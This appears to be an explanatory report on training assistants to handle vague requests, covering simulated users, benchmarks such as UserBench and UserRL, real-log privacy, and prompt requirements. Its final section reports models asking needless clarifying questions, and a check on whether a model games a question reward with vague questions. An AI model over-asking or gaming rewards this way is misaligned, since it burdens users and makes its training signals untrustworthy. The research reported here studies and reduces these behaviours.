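A model trained on real requests can learn their wording. In one project, researchers paired WildChat requests with short descriptions of them, then trained two base models (models without assistant training) to write a request from its description. They trained one on 200,000 pairs and the other on 20,000. As a third generator, they used the largest base version of Llama 3.1 with no extra training but many example pairs in its prompt.

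Requests from all three generators were much harder to tell from real ones than requests from Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary chat model. The generators did less well with requests to coding agents, which differ from most requests in WildChat.

The researchers then connected the Llama generator to Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays a user to test how another behaves. A judge model compared test conversations with real ones and tried to pick out the tests. The generator raised the realism win rate, which is how often the test fooled the judge, from 23% to 47% for the first message. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. The rate for whole conversations did not improve, mainly because the scenarios themselves were suspicious and the conversations escalated unnaturally.

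Realistic first messages may be enough for single-turn training data, but data that teaches a model to ask questions also needs believable user answers to those questions.

A generated request can also sound real but include details that a real user would leave out. A description based only on a real request can't include anything the user left out, so the generator learns to put everything in the description into the request. UserLM, which was also trained on summaries, tended to repeat its goal when researchers gave it every detail. A developer can get a vague request by writing a vague description, but then has no record of the missing information.

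One remedy would be to write each description from the whole conversation. If a user types "Write a cover letter" and explains two messages later that it's for a nursing job, the description would include the job but the opening request would not. The generator would then learn which details people tend to leave out at first, though only those they mention later.

In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua give a reason to test such generators against real text. They trained two models to imitate Reddit comments, one on 10,000 machine-written comments and the other on about 10,000 real ones. The training score, which measured similarity to the target comments, climbed steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. The machine-written comments were also highly predictable to a different language model, while the real ones varied far more.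 A developer who saw only the synthetic results could wrongly conclude that the method worked. Requests differ from comments, but human writing is unpredictable in both.

### Practising with users who hold back

Developers can have an assistant practise with a simulated user whose preferences it must discover, instead of collecting fixed examples. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides an interactive environment of this kind for travel planning. The user's first message gives basic facts about the trip and the kinds of booking required, such as a flight and a hotel. The user reveals a preference when the assistant asks about a relevant topic, or after several turns without progress.

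Even then, the user only hints at the preference. Someone who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is packed and they like to spend little time in transit. The environment has 902 of these hints for 82 preferences, so it offers practice with indirect requests like this, which masking can't produce.

Models from 2025 uncovered few of the preferences. When they could recommend only one option per booking, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most by asking, at 26%. GPT-4o uncovered 24% but made slightly better recommendations, so finding out what a user wants and acting on it are partly separate skills.

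The simulated users in *UserBench* withhold their preferences in a way that is less realistic than their hints. If an assistant asks whether someone wants a direct flight, most people who do will just say yes, and chatbot users are usually blunt. Real users may also volunteer a preference as soon as they see an unsuitable option. *UserBench* combines preferences at random, so its travellers may want things that rarely go together.

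Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, used travel planning as one of eight training and test environments. They first trained small models on example conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. They then improved the models with reinforcement learning. Their most successful scoring rule gave more credit for early progress. With r₁, r₂, ... as the rewards in successive turns and γ as a number between 0 and 1,

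score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

With a discount factor γ of 0.8, a reward of 1 is worth 0.8 in the second turn and 0.41 in the fifth, so a model gets more reward by asking its most useful question first. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 when trained with discounted rewards and 0.508 when trained with a simple sum. GPT-4o, without this training, averaged 0.445.

The researchers trained on five environments and kept three for testing. The table shows how training changed the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model in six of the eight:

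| Environment | Used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Customer service | yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Persuading the user | yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Guessing what the user is thinking of | no | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Asking about vague tasks | no | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Answering questions with web search | no | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The model improved most in travel planning, which it had practised. Its score rose by only 4% in the environment closest to ordinary underspecified requests, where it had to ask about vague tasks. A weaker starting model can gain more. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same training rule to an older 7-billion-parameter model, and its score for vague tasks rose from 1.25 to 1.83. (These scores can exceed 1 because they add up the rewards from each turn.)

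Qian and colleagues also tested their models with real people in two guessing games, and the models did better than with simulated users. The 4-billion-parameter model's score for guessing what the user had in mind rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The simulated users had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people cooperated by giving extra clues. This is encouraging, but the players knew exactly what they were holding back, whereas someone asking for a cover letter may not realise that anything is missing.

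In Suh and colleagues' experiment, practice with an ordinary role-playing model had no detectable benefit with real people. Gains with simulated users therefore need to be confirmed in tests with real people, on tasks that resemble everyday requests.

### Using real requests

Using requests from conversation logs avoids the need to imitate real users. These requests were written by people who wanted something done, and they contain hints, fragments and omissions about as often as that service's users produced them.

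Privacy limits how developers can use real user conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them for someone else. Developers can ask for consent, as WildChat did, but people who agree to share their conversations may write differently from those who refuse.

Removing personal details can also make a complete request look underspecified. If a user asks for a quiet café near a particular street and the developer blanks out the street name, the request seems to lack a location. A model trained on enough of these requests would learn to ask for information it already has. Developers can avoid this by replacing the street name with an invented one.

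Logs also contain noise such as automated prompts, and the usual quality filters would discard many vague requests along with it. A developer who wants to keep the vague requests can instead look for repeated templates and limit the number of messages from each user, since neither step requires judging whether a request is clear.

The hardest problem is that a log doesn't record what the user needed. Users' corrections partly solve this. When someone writes "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", the correction shows what the original request left out. A developer can then pair the original request with a better first reply, knowing that a real user left out that detail and needed it.

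The better reply should usually ask which language the user wants, or state an assumption. It shouldn't simply use JavaScript unless something in the original request pointed to it, because that would teach the model to answer as if it knew something it couldn't have known. Corrections also miss users who accepted a poor answer or gave up, so examples built from them would lean towards obvious, easily fixed mistakes.

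### When a short request is better

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that writing longer requests helps only to a limited extent when models cope badly with missing details. They studied the standing instructions that developers write for applications such as a travel adviser, using 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks.

Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B's to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. In one case, GPT-4o almost stopped using analogies and examples when the instruction to use them was one of many.

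Models also met many requirements that the prompt didn't state. In 41.1% of cases, they did so more than 98% of the time. They did best with formatting, such as starting with a summary (70.7% of cases), and worst with requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather (22.9%). Searching for the best set of requirements to include improved Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% and made prompts more than 40% shorter.

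This supports leaving out only the requirements the model already meets without being told. Omitting a requirement lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, more than GPT-4o lost when given 19 requirements at once. Unstated requirements were also less stable when a newer version replaced a model. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of them, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may handle long lists of requirements better.

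Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, provide stronger evidence for stating requirements explicitly. They had 72 people write Python programs with ChatGPT, using the same task descriptions. One group could start at once, another first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs and outputs, and a third also had to list details such as edge cases, forbidden behaviour and tie-breaking rules. Compared with the first group, the simple template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, and the detailed one by 47.2%.

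Part of that difference may come from the design, because the hidden tests covered much the same categories as the detailed template's headings. But the result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models struggle most with requirements for special situations. In training data, a question about what a program should do with an empty file is therefore probably more useful than one about how to format the answer.

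### Learning to ask too much

A model trained on many vague requests followed by questions may start asking when it doesn't need to. Herlihy and colleagues saw something similar from prompting alone. When they told GPT-4 to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly, it usually asked more than three questions in response to the vaguest requests. Qian and colleagues rarely saw models ask too much in *UserBench*, but those models weren't specially trained to ask questions, so the result doesn't show what such training would do.

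Most requests don't need a clarifying question, so needless ones add up quickly. If 20 of every 100 requests need one, an assistant that asks for clarification on 16 of those and on about a fifth of the other 80 will ask about 32 questions, half of them needless.

Training on matched pairs should help the model learn when a clarifying question is necessary. Each vague request that deserves a question can be paired with a complete version that gets a direct answer, and with a version in which an earlier message supplies the missing detail. The model then can't rely on the topic or length of the request to decide whether to ask. The data also needs vague requests that the model should answer without asking anything, such as a request for a haiku about rain.

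Reinforcement learning can reward useful questions directly. Kong and colleagues score a question by how much the user's reply affects what the model does next:

reward = average of [log p(next action, given the reply) − log p(next action, with the reply hidden)].

The average is over the word-pieces of the next action. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69, if the reply doubles the probability of each one, and zero if the reply makes no difference. The method combines this question reward with a reward for completing the task, and gives the question reward less weight when some attempts at a task clearly succeed more than others.

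With the 7-billion-parameter model, this approach averaged 0.455 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.395 for the *UserRL* method. Rewarding informative replies alone gave only 0.312, so the model also needed to learn from whether it had helped the user.

The researchers checked whether the model was being rewarded for vague questions like "Can you tell me more?" Among the 10% of turns with the highest question rewards, 58.8% asked about a specific relevant detail and 12.4% asked general, open-ended questions. When they stopped adjusting the weight of the question reward, general questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

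All of these tests used simulated users, who don't get annoyed by repeated questions. Qian and colleagues expect real users to tolerate a few clarifying questions but to find long or repetitive questioning frustrating. Measuring how much questioning people will tolerate would require real users who have their own tasks and are free to stop answering.
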